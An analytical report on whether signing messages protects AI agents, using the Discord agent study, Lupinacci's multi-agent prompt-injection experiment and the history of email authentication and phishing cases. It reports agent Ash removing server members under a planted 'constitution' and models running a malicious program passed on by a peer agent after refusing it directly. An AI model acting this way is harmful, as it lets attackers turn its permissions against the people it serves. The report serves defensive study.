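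Parties other than the operator can also shape what an agent reports. In the Discord study, an agent named Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI trains and hosts. When a researcher asked about the sentencing of the Hong Kong media owner Jimmy Lai, Quinn's answer broke off with an "unknown error". The same happened on other politically sensitive subjects, and Shapira and colleagues attribute it to the provider. A signature on Quinn's messages would have identified Quinn as the sender without revealing the provider's influence on them.

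An honest agent can relay a fraudster's claim in a signed message. Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier emails agent A to say that the supplier's bank details have changed. A does not act on the email but includes its text in a signed message to agent B. If A pastes the text in without comment, B will conclude that A said the details have changed. If A marks it as a quotation, B can conclude only that A received such an email.

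Abadi and Tuttle added a notation for forwarded text to distinguish it from what a participant says itself. In their logic, a participant that marks something as forwarded without having received it counts as having said it. This stops a dishonest participant from escaping responsibility by quoting an invented source. In practice, the recipient can't see the sender's inbox, so it can't tell an invented quotation from a real one unless the original author signed the text. The recipient's model may also ignore the mark, even when it is correct.

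### Ash's "constitution"

The "constitution" that a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt involved both hijacking and relaying. The researcher could trigger the document's rules by asking Ash to read it and follow it that day. Besides the "holidays", he added a table of "banned members" with alleged reasons such as violence or breaches of privacy. He then asked Ash, as owner of the Discord server, to enforce the bans. Ash removed several people, including some researchers on the study.

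Discord's identity and permission checks would not have prevented the removals, because they came from Ash's real account and Ash had the right to remove members.

Checking where Ash's rules came from would have been harder than it sounds, because Ash itself had put the link to the constitution in its memory file. A harness that checked who wrote that entry would have correctly identified Ash, even though the researcher controlled the text behind the link. Shapira and colleagues see the attack as evidence that Ash was poor at reasoning about why it followed its rules and at noticing when an outsider changed them.

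Ash relayed the link to another agent, Jarvis. A signature on that message would not have covered the linked page, so Jarvis could have verified the message and still read a hostile rule added to the page later. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash shared the link, but not that Jarvis followed the instructions on the page.

How far such an attack spreads depends partly on how readily an agent obeys its peers.

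### Obeying a peer after refusing a person

Lupinacci and colleagues tested this with the same 18 models. They built two agents. One talked to the user and read documents, and the other could run commands on the computer. A document contained hidden instructions for the first agent to get a malicious program running. The first agent couldn't run the program itself, so it passed the command to the second.

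They compared the result with results for a single agent that got the instruction from a document or directly from the attacker. They tested each model on six versions of the malicious prompt, running each version up to three times.

| How the instruction arrived | Models that ran the program at least once |
|---|---|
| Directly from the attacker | 17 of 18 |
| Hidden in a document | 15 of 18 |
| From another agent | 18 of 18 |

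Llama 4 was the only model that never obeyed the direct request. Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never obeyed the command in the document, but all three ran the program when another agent passed on the command. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peer agents as inherently trustworthy and apply weaker safeguards to their requests.

The experiment shows that a model can refuse a command from one source and carry it out for another. It is weaker evidence that models in general trust peers more, because most of them obeyed every source. The comparison with the document is based on three models. If each had been equally likely to differ in either direction, all three would have differed in this direction by chance one time in eight. The totals also count a model that obeyed once in 18 runs the same as one that obeyed every time.

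The peer's request differed in other ways too. The second agent's only job was to carry out instructions from the first, while the single agents dealt with a user. The first agent also passed on the bare command, without the persuasive text that had surrounded it in the document. That text may have made the three models suspicious. Lupinacci and colleagues argue that they isolated trust between agents by keeping each agent's internal structure the same, but this does not rule out an effect of the role or the wording. A cleaner test would give one model the same text in the same role and change only the sender's name.

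In the direct test, five models recognized the prompt as malicious and ran the program anyway. Lupinacci and colleagues suggest that models treat access to a tool as permission to use it, and in these cases the prompt also stressed urgency. The models date from July 2025 or earlier and had only minimal security instructions, so the totals may not hold for current models.

Signatures would not have changed the result for the pair of agents, because the first agent really did send the command. They could make matters worse if the harness labeled the request "verified" and that label made the second model more likely to obey. Lupinacci and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

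### "I am still me"

Doug and Mira faced the opposite problem. A researcher's email urged them to distrust their real owner, Andy, as an impostor. They recognized Andy by his Discord ID, so they asked Andy through the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly taken over.

A little arithmetic shows why the reply "I am still me, your creator" was worthless as evidence. Suppose the agents had put the chance of a takeover at 5%. The real Andy would almost certainly confirm that he was Andy, and so would an impostor. If each would do so 95% of the time, the chance of a takeover after the reply is

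(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.05,

which is where it started. A reply is informative only if the real owner is more likely to send it than an impostor.

A signature could have met this condition. Suppose Andy kept a signing key on a separate device, and someone who had taken over his accounts would have the key in only 10% of cases. A signed reply would then lower the probability that his accounts had been taken over from 5% to about 0.6%. But if the email had claimed that an impostor also had the key, a signed reply would be as circular as the unsigned one. A receiver has to check a suspected compromise through something the suspected attacker doesn't control.

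The agents still reached the right answer. The email came from the researcher's own address, and they had no good reason to think that Andy had written it. But they seem to have been more confident than the evidence justified. One of them said on Discord that the other had "caught it too" and called this "good redundancy". Both relied on the same Discord account, so if it had been compromised, both would probably have been wrong.

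The researcher then offered to prove he was Andy with a photograph or by answering questions. Doug replied, "If I accept those, I'm letting you define what counts as proof." Shapira and colleagues find this reasoning sound, but note that it would also prevent a real owner who had lost his accounts from regaining his agents' trust.

### Three generals, one of them a traitor

Doug and Mira compared notes and learned little from it. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out when comparing notes does help. They imagined an army camped around an enemy city. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The generals need a procedure that satisfies two conditions:

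- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

With three generals and unsigned messages, no procedure can guarantee both if one of them is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 may find himself in either of these situations:

| | Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
|---|---|---|
| The commander tells Lieutenant 1 | Attack | Attack |
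| The commander tells Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Retreat |
| Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said | Retreat | Retreat |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages in both situations, so he has to act the same way in both. When Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. He must therefore also attack when the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. So when the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

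The lieutenants fail even though each knows who handed him every message. Lamport and colleagues assume this, along with reliable delivery, so a traitor can't pose as anyone else or interfere with messages between the other two. Agents connected by mutual TLS have roughly the same assurance but, like the lieutenants, they have no proof of what a sender told someone else.

Signatures let lieutenants prove what their commander ordered. A summary also titled *The Byzantine Generals Problem* states the extra assumption that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature and anyone can check it. A treacherous lieutenant can't claim that a loyal commander ordered a retreat, because he has no signed order to show. If the commander is the traitor and signs two different orders, the two lieutenants show them to each other and learn that he is a traitor. They can then follow a rule agreed beforehand,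 such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues state that with unforgeable messages the problem has a solution for any number of generals and traitors.

A treacherous commander could instead sign the same order for both lieutenants, sending them into an ambush. The lieutenants compare the orders, find that they match, and attack together. Both conditions hold, since the loyal lieutenants agree and the second condition applies only to a loyal commander.

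If a hijacked agent A gave agents B and C different account numbers for a supplier, B and C could compare the signed messages and prove that A had contradicted itself. But if A gave both of them the attacker's account number, they would find no contradiction and would both pay the attacker.

Lamport and colleagues' method for limiting the harm that traitors do to the plan relies on voting. Each general reports his own observation of the enemy, and all of them follow the majority. A few traitors can then sway the decision only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice is clearly bad. Signatures reduce the number of generals needed. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed that a group generally needs 3n + 1 processors to tolerate n faulty ones, but only 2n + 1 with digital signatures. With one traitor, that is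 three generals instead of four.

A vote works only if most of the voters are uncompromised, which is doubtful for agents. Ten copies of one agent that read the same poisoned document may all be compromised at once. Using different models may not help much. Lupinacci and colleagues wrote their prompts to work without model-specific changes, and hidden text from the same small set succeeded with 15 of 18 models.

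### What signing changes among 1,000 messages

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) presents a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent system has zero power to detect an attack confined to a different layer. Applied to signatures, this would mean that verifying a message's origin gives the receiver no information about whether the sender is compromised.

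Suppose agent B receives 1,000 messages. 900 are honest, 90 are forged by attackers under the names of trusted agents, and 10 come from trusted agents that attackers have hijacked. B's harness then begins rejecting every message without a valid signature. If every genuine sender signs correctly and B has the right public keys, this removes the 90 forgeries. B accepts the other 910 messages, including the 10 from hijacked agents, so the hostile share falls from 10% to about 1.1%.

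So a valid signature gives B some evidence about whether a message is hostile, but none about whether a genuine sender has been hijacked. Of the 910 messages that really came from the agents they named, 10 came from hijacked agents. All 10 have valid signatures and pass the check, and repeating it or using longer keys would not remove any of them.

Signing also lets an investigator trace each of the ten remaining messages to the agent that sent it, whereas a forged message leads to an agent that had nothing to do with it. The investigator still has to find out who was controlling the sending agent.

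The drop to 1.1% depends on attackers giving up when their forgeries fail. They might hijack agents instead, much as phishers can send mail from domains that pass authentication. The table shows the effect of replacing some of the 90 forgeries with messages from hijacked agents while the number of honest messages stays at 900.

| Forgeries replaced | Messages B accepts | Hostile messages among them | Hostile share |
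|---|---|---|---|
| None | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 30 | 940 | 40 | 4.3% |
| 60 | 970 | 70 | 7.2% |
| All 90 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

If attackers replace all 90, the hostile share returns to its original level, but every hostile message now passes verification. The share could rise even higher, because an attacker who controls one busy agent can send as many messages from it as its operator allows.

How many attackers would switch from forgery to hijacking depends on how much harder hijacking is. Posing as Chris took only a display name and a new private channel, while the researcher behind the constitution had to win Ash's cooperation and reword his instructions after each refusal. This suggests that hijacking takes more effort. But the hidden text used by Lupinacci and colleagues required no contact with the agent or its user, only a document that the agent would read. An attacker who can easily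 plant such documents may be able to switch with little extra effort.

The outcome also depends on whether B becomes less careful once messages are signed. Suppose B receives 100 hostile messages, 90 of which are forgeries that signing would block. Before signing, B is wary and acts on 30% of the hostile messages, which leads to 30 harmful actions. After signing, B trusts anything verified and acts on 80% of the hostile messages that get through. If attackers don't adapt, B takes 8 harmful actions. Once they replace 28 of the forgeries with messages that pass verification, B is slightly worse off than before signing, and if they replace all 90, B takes 80 harmful actions. If B had stayed as wary as before, it would have taken 3 harmful actions with no forgeries replaced and 30 with all of them replaced.

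## How email authentication works and what it did to forged sender addresses

The example of 1,000 messages assumed that signing removes every forgery. Email providers have been trying to remove forged senders for more than twenty years, and they are still far from removing all of them.

The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which moves messages between mail servers, dates from 1982. Its designers included no way to verify a sender (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, *Lazy Gatekeepers*, 2023).

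### Two sender addresses

To deliver a message, the sending server connects to the receiving server and gives it a sender address and a recipient address, which make up the envelope. It then sends the message itself, which begins with header lines such as "From", "To" and "Subject". *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues) calls the sender address on the envelope the envelope-From and the one in the header the message-From. Servers use the envelope-From, for example, to return mail they can't deliver. Most email programs show the reader only the message-From.

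SMTP doesn't check the sender address on the envelope or the one in the "From" line, so a sender can write anything in both. Receivers can't simply reject mail in which the two differ, because honest senders often have a reason for the difference. For example, a shop may hire a mailing company that writes the shop's address in the "From" line and its own on the envelope, so that undeliverable mail comes back there.

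### One forged bank message

Suppose a bank owns the domain bank.example and an attacker owns mailer.example. The attacker sends an email saying "Your account is locked" and puts alerts@bank.example in the "From" line. The receiving provider can run three checks on the email.

The first is the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which appeared in 2003 in response to forged addresses in spam and phishing. A domain's owner uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains, to publish a list of the servers that may send the domain's mail. The receiver looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the server delivering the message is on it.

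If the attacker puts bank.example in the envelope address, SPF fails because his server isn't on the bank's list. He can instead use a domain he controls, such as mailer.example, and publish a list for it that includes his server. SPF then passes, but the reader still sees the bank's address in the From line.

The second check, DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), uses digital signatures. The sending server signs the body and some of the header lines, including "From", and names the signing domain. The receiver fetches that domain's public key from the DNS and verifies the signature. The attacker can't sign as bank.example without the bank's private key, but he can sign as mailer.example, and that signature is valid. He could also leave the message unsigned. As Länge and colleagues note, the receiver then can't tell whether the sender is an impostor or just doesn't use DKIM.

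Both checks verify a domain that the attacker chose. Agent B would have the same problem if it accepted an order with any valid signature, instead of requiring one that verifies against the key it has stored for agent A.

The third check, Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC), closes this gap. The receiver takes the domain from the visible "From" line and looks up the owner's published DMARC record. The message passes only if SPF or DKIM passes for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, call this match "alignment". In the usual, relaxed form, news.bank.example matches bank.example because both belong to the same organization, while in the strict form the domains must be identical. The attacker's domain doesn't match in either form.

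| Check | What the receiver looks up | What it compares | Result for the forged message |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | Server list of mailer.example | The list and the delivering server | Pass |
| DKIM | Public key of mailer.example | The key, the signature and the message | Pass |
| DMARC | DMARC record of bank.example | The domains that passed and the "From" domain | Fail |

The bank's record also contains a policy for messages that fail. With "none", the bank expresses no preference. With "quarantine", it asks the receiver to treat the message as suspicious, and with "reject", it tells the receiver that the use of its name is not valid. The bank can also ask for reports about mail that uses its domain. Receivers may ignore both the policy and the request for reports. Herr and Levine describe DMARC as one of several inputs a provider may use to decide what to do with a message.

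A pass means only that the domain's owner authorized the use of the domain. None of the three checks verifies the part of the address before the @ sign, so the bank's own mail server has to stop an intern from writing as the director. DMARC also deals only with forgeries of the exact domain, and malicious mail from a domain the attacker owns can pass all three checks.

### Forwarding and mailing lists

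Genuine mail can also fail authentication checks. Suppose a customer of the bank forwards mail from an old university address to her Gmail account. Gmail receives the bank's statement from the university's server, which isn't on the bank's SPF list, so SPF fails. Some forwarding servers put their own address on the envelope. SPF then passes for the university's domain, but that domain doesn't match the bank's. The bank's DKIM signature remains valid as long as the university's server doesn't change anything the signature covers, and the statement can pass DMARC on that signature alone.

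A mailing list usually does change the message. If an employee of the bank writes to a gardening list, the list's software may add "[gardening]" to the subject line and an unsubscribe link at the bottom. The signature then no longer matches the message, and SPF doesn't help for the same reason as before, so DMARC fails. If the bank's policy is "reject", the subscribers' providers may refuse a message the employee really wrote. An agent that shortened or translated a signed order before passing it on would break the signature in the same way.

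The list's operator can get around this by replacing the author's address in the "From" line with the list's own. The message then passes DMARC for the list's domain, but subscribers can no longer verify that it came from the bank.

Herr and Levine's document is the current DMARC standard, which the IETF published in May 2026. According to The Rejected Folder's *RFC 9989, 9990, 9991 (May 2026) explained*, the working group spent more than seven years on the revision, and the 2015 version never had the IETF's formal endorsement. The new version removes a setting that let domain owners apply their policy to only a percentage of failing messages. An attacker could get past it by sending more mail. Owners now set a test flag to try out a policy. The revision still relies on SPF and DKIM, so it doesn't solve the forwarding problem.

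An earlier attempt at a solution, an experimental protocol called ARC, is on its way out. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, propose to retire it. The IETF's DKIM working group is developing a replacement for DKIM itself, which Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026) describe in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*. In outline, the employee's message to the gardening list would travel like this:

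1. The bank's server signs the message together with the envelope's sender and recipient, which here is the list.
2. The list's software makes its changes and records how to undo them. It then adds its own signature, which covers the new sender and recipient.
3. The subscriber's provider checks the list's signature, undoes the changes and checks the bank's signature against the original text.

The provider can then see that the bank's employee wrote the message and that the list added a link. The provider still has to decide whether to trust the list, because a hostile list could add a harmful link and sign it correctly. Clayton and colleagues expect providers to track the reputation of systems that alter mail.

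DKIM2 also addresses replays. Under the original DKIM, a spammer can get a respectable provider to sign one message and then send copies to a million people, each with a valid signature. This works because the signature doesn't cover the envelope's recipient, so it lacks the protection that the recipient field gave agent A's order. With DKIM2, the signature covers the recipient, and the receiving provider can see that the signer addressed the message to someone else.

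DKIM2 is not yet a standard. The latest draft, by Clayton and colleagues at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, is dated 1 November 2026. Even after DKIM2 becomes a standard, a mailing list would have to adopt it before its subscribers could benefit.

### How many domains use SPF and DMARC

Domain owners were slow to adopt SPF and DMARC. Czybik and colleagues combined earlier measurements of the million most popular domains with their own from 2023. The share with an SPF list rose from 36.7% in 2014 to 60.2% in 2023, and the share with a DMARC record rose from 0.5% to 22.6%. The studies used different popularity rankings, so the trend is more reliable than the exact differences. Länge and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement in which about half of the top million domains had a DMARC record.

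An SPF list doesn't guarantee much protection. Czybik and colleagues examined more than 12 million domains between January and May 2023 and found that 56.5% had a list. Of those lists, 2.9% contained errors that could stop them from working, such as typos or references to nonexistent lists. The team sent operators 111,951 emails about most of these errors. Two weeks later, the number of errors had fallen by 3.3%.

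Lists that authorize too many addresses are a more common weakness. About a third of the domains with SPF authorized fewer than 20 addresses, but 34.7% authorized more than 100,000. Most of the long lists were long because the domain owner had included the whole list of a large email or hosting provider, often on the provider's advice. Anyone who can send mail from one of those addresses, perhaps as another customer of the provider, may be able to write the victim's domain on the envelope and pass SPF. If the "From" line shows the same domain, the forgery passes DMARC too. Czybik and colleagues showed in a case study that such lists make forgery easier.

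Länge and colleagues measured what owners ask receivers to do. They checked the DMARC records of 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. On the first day, the records divided as follows:

| What the domain's record asked for | Number of domains |
|---|---|
| No record found | 44,414 |
| Invalid record | 625 |
| No action, for the domain or its subdomains | 28,133 |
| Stricter treatment of only some failing messages | 983 |
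| At least quarantine for every failing message | 11,163 |
| Rejection of every failing message | 14,682 |

More than half of the domains had a record, but the owners of only about one in seven asked receivers to reject every forgery. The third row includes owners who protected their main domain but not its subdomains. If the bank did this, the attacker could send email from an invented subdomain such as support.bank.example.

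A domain owner has good reason to start with "none", because they can use the reports to find genuine mail that fails and fix the cause before asking anyone to reject messages. Länge and colleagues recommend starting this way and then moving to "reject". Few owners made that move during the eight-month study. In that time, 89% of domains didn't change category, and the share that both rejected every failure and asked for reports rose from 13.1% to 14.8%.

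### Gmail's requirements and the 75% fall

Large email providers can put more pressure on domain owners than a standard can. In 2022, Gmail began requiring some form of authentication for every email sent to its addresses. The number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users receive then fell by 75%, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023), a post by a Google product manager.

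Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* later reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65% and that 265 billion fewer were sent in 2024. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, took these numbers from a Forbes article that attributed them to Google, so they are less direct evidence than Kumaran's post. Neither post explains how Google counted the messages. If both figures refer to the same yearly total, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages remained in 2024, or nearly 400 million a day.

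Both percentages measure unauthenticated mail, which is not the same as spam or fraud. The forged bank message passed SPF and DKIM as mailer.example, so it would have counted as authenticated, and the 2022 rule would have let it through. A club newsletter from a misconfigured server would have counted as unauthenticated.

Suppose Gmail users receive 1,000 unauthenticated messages. Honest senders of 700 of them start to use SPF, and so do spammers who send another 50 from their own domains. Unauthenticated mail falls by 75%, but users still receive all 1,000 messages. The real fall surely included some blocked forgeries, and Kumaran writes that the rule helped Gmail block billions of malicious messages. But we can't tell from the 75% figure how many of those used someone else's domain.

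The amounts are also small compared with the total of unwanted mail. Kumaran said Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, while 265 billion a year is about 0.7 billion a day.

Gmail's February 2024 rules address forgery more directly. They apply to bulk senders, those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, these senders must use both SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC record, and the domain in the "From" line must match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. A bulk mailing of the forged bank message would break that last rule, whatever policy the bank had published. Since November 2025, Google has been stepping up enforcement by temporarily or permanently rejecting mail that breaks its requirements.

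The rules still leave several gaps:

- A DMARC policy of "none" is enough, so a bulk sender can comply without asking anyone to reject forgeries of its own domain.
- An attacker who sends 500 messages a day is not a bulk sender. Whether Gmail stops him depends more on the bank's policy and on Gmail's other filters.
- Forwarded mail and mailing-list mail don't have to meet the matching rule, since genuine messages of both kinds often can't.
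- The requirements cover only mail to personal accounts. They don't protect an agent that reads its mail through a company's Google Workspace account, although the DMARC policies of the domains that write to it may.

Yahoo introduced similar rules in 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. Länge and colleagues credit the three companies with part of the growth in DMARC records. Valimail counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024, but says most email marketers chose the policy "none" and did not ask for reports. Many senders seem to have aimed to get their own mail delivered rather than to protect other people from forgeries in their name.

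### Genuine mail that fails because of the DNS

Errors in the checks do more harm when receivers enforce them more strictly. All three checks depend on the DNS, and a receiver that can't get an answer from it can't verify the message. In *The Fragility of DNS-Based Security Under Imperfect DNS Operation*, a February 2026 workshop paper, Hager and Petrlic investigated why providers were rejecting mail from senders who had set everything up correctly.

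Over four months, researchers sent 109,649 identical, correctly authenticated emails from six domains to accounts at Microsoft and Google. They varied the DKIM key length and the company hosting the domain's DNS records. The table shows the share of messages whose DKIM check ended in a temporary error.

| Length of DKIM key | DNS records at Amazon | DNS records at Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 0% | 0% |
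| 2,048 bits | 8–9% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4,096 bits | 11–13% | 11–13% |

All the errors occurred at Microsoft. Hager and Petrlic trace them to the size of the DNS answers. A basic answer can hold up to 512 bytes, and anything longer needs either an extension called EDNS or a second request over a slower connection. A 2,048-bit key takes up 410 bytes, which fits into Cloudflare's answers but not into Amazon's, because Amazon's also list the servers responsible for the domain. A 4,096-bit key is too long for both.

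The pattern in the table supports this explanation, but there is less evidence about what goes wrong inside Microsoft. Hager and Petrlic found a Microsoft DNS server without EDNS, but that server handles queries about where to deliver mail to Microsoft's customers. The software that looks up other people's keys may be a different system.

A message that fails its DKIM check can still pass DMARC through SPF, so the percentages also don't show how much mail was lost. But SPF has a similar weakness. Many online services ask companies to prove that they own a domain by adding a text record to its DNS, and the receiver has to download all of the domain's text records to find the SPF list. Adobe's domain had 69 text records, 67 of them for proving ownership. When Hager and Petrlic added extra records to one of their test domains, its SPF errors doubled.

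Administrators therefore have an incentive to keep using short keys, which are easier to break. Ed25519 public keys are much shorter, so administrators would not have to choose between short keys and security. However, Hager and Petrlic found no email provider that signs with Ed25519, and Microsoft and Google rejected messages that carried only an Ed25519 signature.

Some lookups will also fail for an agent that has to fetch a public key to check a payment order. Its harness could retry later, which is safe but delays the payment. If the harness instead accepted the order unchecked, an attacker could get a forged order through by disrupting the lookup.

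### How far forgery of exact domains has fallen

None of these measurements counts forged bank messages before and after DMARC. DMARC reports come closest, because they record mail that uses a domain and fails the checks. But the failures include forwarded mail and mail from the domain owner's badly configured servers as well as forgeries, so failures could fall just because the owner fixed its servers.

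The case for a large reduction in forged addresses rests on how the checks work. Forging the bank's exact domain used to be trivial, but it is now hard if the bank's policy is "reject", its SPF list is short and the receiver honors the policy. The attacker then can't deliver his message under bank.example from his own server. He would need the bank's private key, access to a server on its list, or control of its DNS records.

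In April 2025, the owners of about 85% of the domains that Länge and colleagues checked did not ask receiving mail servers to reject every forgery. The share whose owners asked for both reports and the rejection of all messages that fail authentication would take about 14 years to reach half if it kept growing by 1.7 percentage points every eight months. But the sample came from a list of websites ranked by popularity, and the domains that attackers most want to forge may be better protected than average. A survey of banks, tax offices and delivery companies would be more informative.

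Receivers also vary in how they handle DMARC failures. A 2023 study by Blechschmidt and Stock, as summarized by Hager and Petrlic, found that only 25 of 47 major email providers acted on these failures and that forged senders could get through at 28. The study predates the rules of 2024 and 2025, and enforcement may have improved since.

The forwarding problem also gives some domain owners a reason to delay a stricter policy. A company whose staff write to mailing lists risks losing their messages if it moves to "reject", so it may prefer to stay at "none" until DKIM2 or something similar is widely used.

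## Why authenticated email can still be spam or phishing

Even if the bank's DMARC policy stops every forgery of its exact domain, an attacker can still reach its customers with mail that passes DMARC, without defeating any of the checks.

### Six kinds of hostile mail that pass

| What the attacker does | Sender the customer sees | What the DMARC pass correctly establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sends spam from his own domain | offers@mailer.example | The owner of mailer.example authorized it |
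| Registers a look-alike domain | alerts@bank-support.example | The owner of bank-support.example authorized it |
| Sets a misleading display name | "Example Bank", with a mailer.example address behind it | The owner of mailer.example authorized it |
| Hijacks an employee's account | The employee's real address at the bank | The bank's server sent it |
| Gets an online service to send his text | The service's real address | The service sent it |
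| Replays a signed message | The original signer's address | The signer once signed this text |

In the first three rows the attacker owns the domain, so he can publish any SPF list and DKIM key he likes. The display name fools people for the same reason it fooled Ash. Many email programs show the name in large type and the address in small type or not at all. Sendmarc, which sells DMARC services and also products against look-alike domains and stolen passwords, acknowledges that DMARC doesn't cover either of those threats.

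Phishing from hijacked accounts is harder to spot because it comes from a real address. Darktrace, another security vendor, describes phishing emails sent from the accounts of companies that mostly seemed familiar to the recipients, with routine subject lines such as "Proposal Document". The emails passed SPF and in some cases DKIM and DMARC, and Microsoft's filter rated them as not spam.

Attackers can abuse a legitimate service without breaking into anything. Stanford University's *Phishing Alert* warns of invitations to edit a Google document or fill in a Google form that come from real google.com addresses. Google sends the invitation, but the attacker controls the document or form it links to.

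### The Proofpoint relay, 2024

Proofpoint sells email filtering to large companies. A customer such as Disney can send its outgoing mail through a Proofpoint server, which signs the mail with a DKIM key that Disney has set up for this purpose. Disney also puts the server on its SPF list. Guardio Labs' *EchoSpoofing*, an investigation by a security company, describes how a spammer got such servers to sign his own mail:

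1. On a rented server, he wrote an email with a disney.com address in the "From" line.
2. He sent it through a Microsoft 365 account that he controlled. Microsoft makes customers prove that they own a domain before they write from it, but it did not apply this rule to mail that an account merely relayed.
3. The account passed the email to Disney's Proofpoint server, whose address he could work out from Disney's public DNS records.
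4. The Proofpoint server accepted the email because it came from Microsoft 365, signed it with Disney's key and delivered it to Gmail.

The mistake was in the fourth step, where Proofpoint's setting let a customer accept outgoing mail from Microsoft 365 without specifying which Microsoft 365 account was its own. Unless the customer had added a rule by hand, the setting accepted mail from anyone's Microsoft 365 account.

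Gmail's checks all gave the correct result. The delivering server was on Disney's SPF list, the signature matched Disney's public key, and the domains matched the "From" line, so DMARC passed. A stricter DMARC policy at Disney would not have helped, because a policy applies only to messages that fail. The relay was responsible for checking whether Disney had written the email, which Gmail had no way to do.

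According to Proofpoint, the spammer could fake the "From" line but not the envelope address, but the Gmail record that Guardio Labs published shows a disney.com address on the envelope. DMARC passes in either case because a matching DKIM signature is enough without SPF.

The two companies also describe the scale differently. Guardio Labs estimates an average of 3 million emails a day forged in the names of Disney, IBM, Nike, Best Buy and others from January 2024, with peaks of 14 million. Proofpoint gives no total, but says that "a small number" of customers were affected and that not all the forged mail got through. Neither is a neutral source, because Guardio Labs benefits if its discovery looks large and Proofpoint benefits if the incident looks small. But Guardio Labs also found one of the spammer's control panels open to the internet and set to send about 2.8 million emails per batch,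 which makes its estimate more believable.

Proofpoint responded by having customers list the Microsoft accounts that may use their relay and refusing all others by default. In a security notice on this kind of spoofing, Drennan, Sarvepalli and Snoke advise domain owners who need high assurance to sign their own mail rather than leave it to a hosting provider. If Disney had done so, the relay would have sent the spammer's mail unsigned, but the mail might still have passed DMARC through SPF if Guardio Labs is right about the envelope.

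An operator of agents could make the same mistake with a shared gateway that signs any message from inside the company's network. Every signature would be valid, but agent B would learn only that the message had come through the gateway.

### The Google subpoena, April 2025

In April 2025 Nick Johnson, a software developer, publicized an email from no-reply@google.com. The Hacker News' *Phishers Exploit Google Sites and DKIM Replay* (2025) quotes him as saying that "it really was sent from no-reply@google.com". The email said that a law enforcement authority had subpoenaed the contents of the recipient's Google account. A link led to a copy of Google's support page and then to a fake sign-in page, both on Google Sites, where anyone can publish pages under a google.com address.

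EasyDMARC's *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack*, by a company that sells DMARC services, traces the message and reports a successful reproduction of the attack:

1. The attacker registered a domain, opened a mailbox there with an address that began "me@", and set up a Google account for it.
2. He registered an app that could ask for access to Google accounts. In the field for the app's name, he entered the whole text of the phishing message.
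3. He gave the app access to his own account. Google sent a security alert about this to his mailbox, with the app's "name" in the text, and signed it.
4. He had the alert forwarded to his victims without changing anything the signature covered.

When the alert reached a victim's Gmail account, SPF passed only for the forwarding company's domain, which doesn't match google.com. DMARC still passed because the message had a valid DKIM signature from accounts.google.com, which does match. Gmail placed the message in the same conversation as the victim's genuine security alerts. It also showed the message as sent "to me", as it does with mail addressed to the account's owner, because the original recipient address began with "me@".

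These passes were also correct. The bank statement that a customer forwarded from her old university address passed the same way. A careful reader could have noticed that Gmail listed one domain as the signer and an unrelated one as the mailer. But legitimate forwarding often produces the same mismatch, so Gmail can't reject every message that has it.

The attack depended on two weaknesses. Google put a stranger's text into a message and signed it, and the signature did not identify the intended recipient. Google told The Hacker News that it had rolled out protections, and an EasyDMARC employee says Google now limits what an app's name can contain. That removes the first weakness but not the second, which DKIM2 would address because its signatures cover the recipient. EasyDMARC recommends that high-risk domains replace their DKIM keys every 30 days or sooner, but this would hardly have helped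 here, since a forwarding rule can relay the alert within seconds.

Abnormal AI's *Replay, Reuse, and Rob* (2025), another vendor's analysis, reports that Microsoft flagged the message after it had passed the authentication checks at the early stops on its route.

Other services have the same weakness when they put a customer's text into their own notifications. devtake reports that scammers named a Microsoft 365 organization "Your Bitcoin Purchased of USD 498.95", followed by a phone number. They then had Microsoft send the victim a verification code, and the organization's name appeared in the subject line of a genuine Microsoft email. devtake is a weak source, but the method is close to the one EasyDMARC reproduced.

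### How much phishing passes DMARC

Luo, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, compared over 800,000 phishing emails with about 4 billion others. Their data came from Barracuda Networks, a security company where some of them worked, and covered thousands of organizations using Microsoft's Office 365 in January 2020, October 2020 and January 2021. All the emails had passed any filter in front of the organizations' accounts, though some had landed in spam folders.

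Barracuda's software labeled the phishing by its text and links, without looking at which network had sent it. Barracuda's analysts estimated that over 99% of its phishing labels were right, and Luo and colleagues checked about 500 by hand. They found these pass rates for January 2020, and similar ones for the other months:

| Check passed | Phishing | Clean mail |
|---|---|---|
| DMARC | 10.4% | 30.0% |
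| At least one of SPF and DKIM | 23.3% | 39.6% |
| Both SPF and DKIM | 10.1% | 10.0% |
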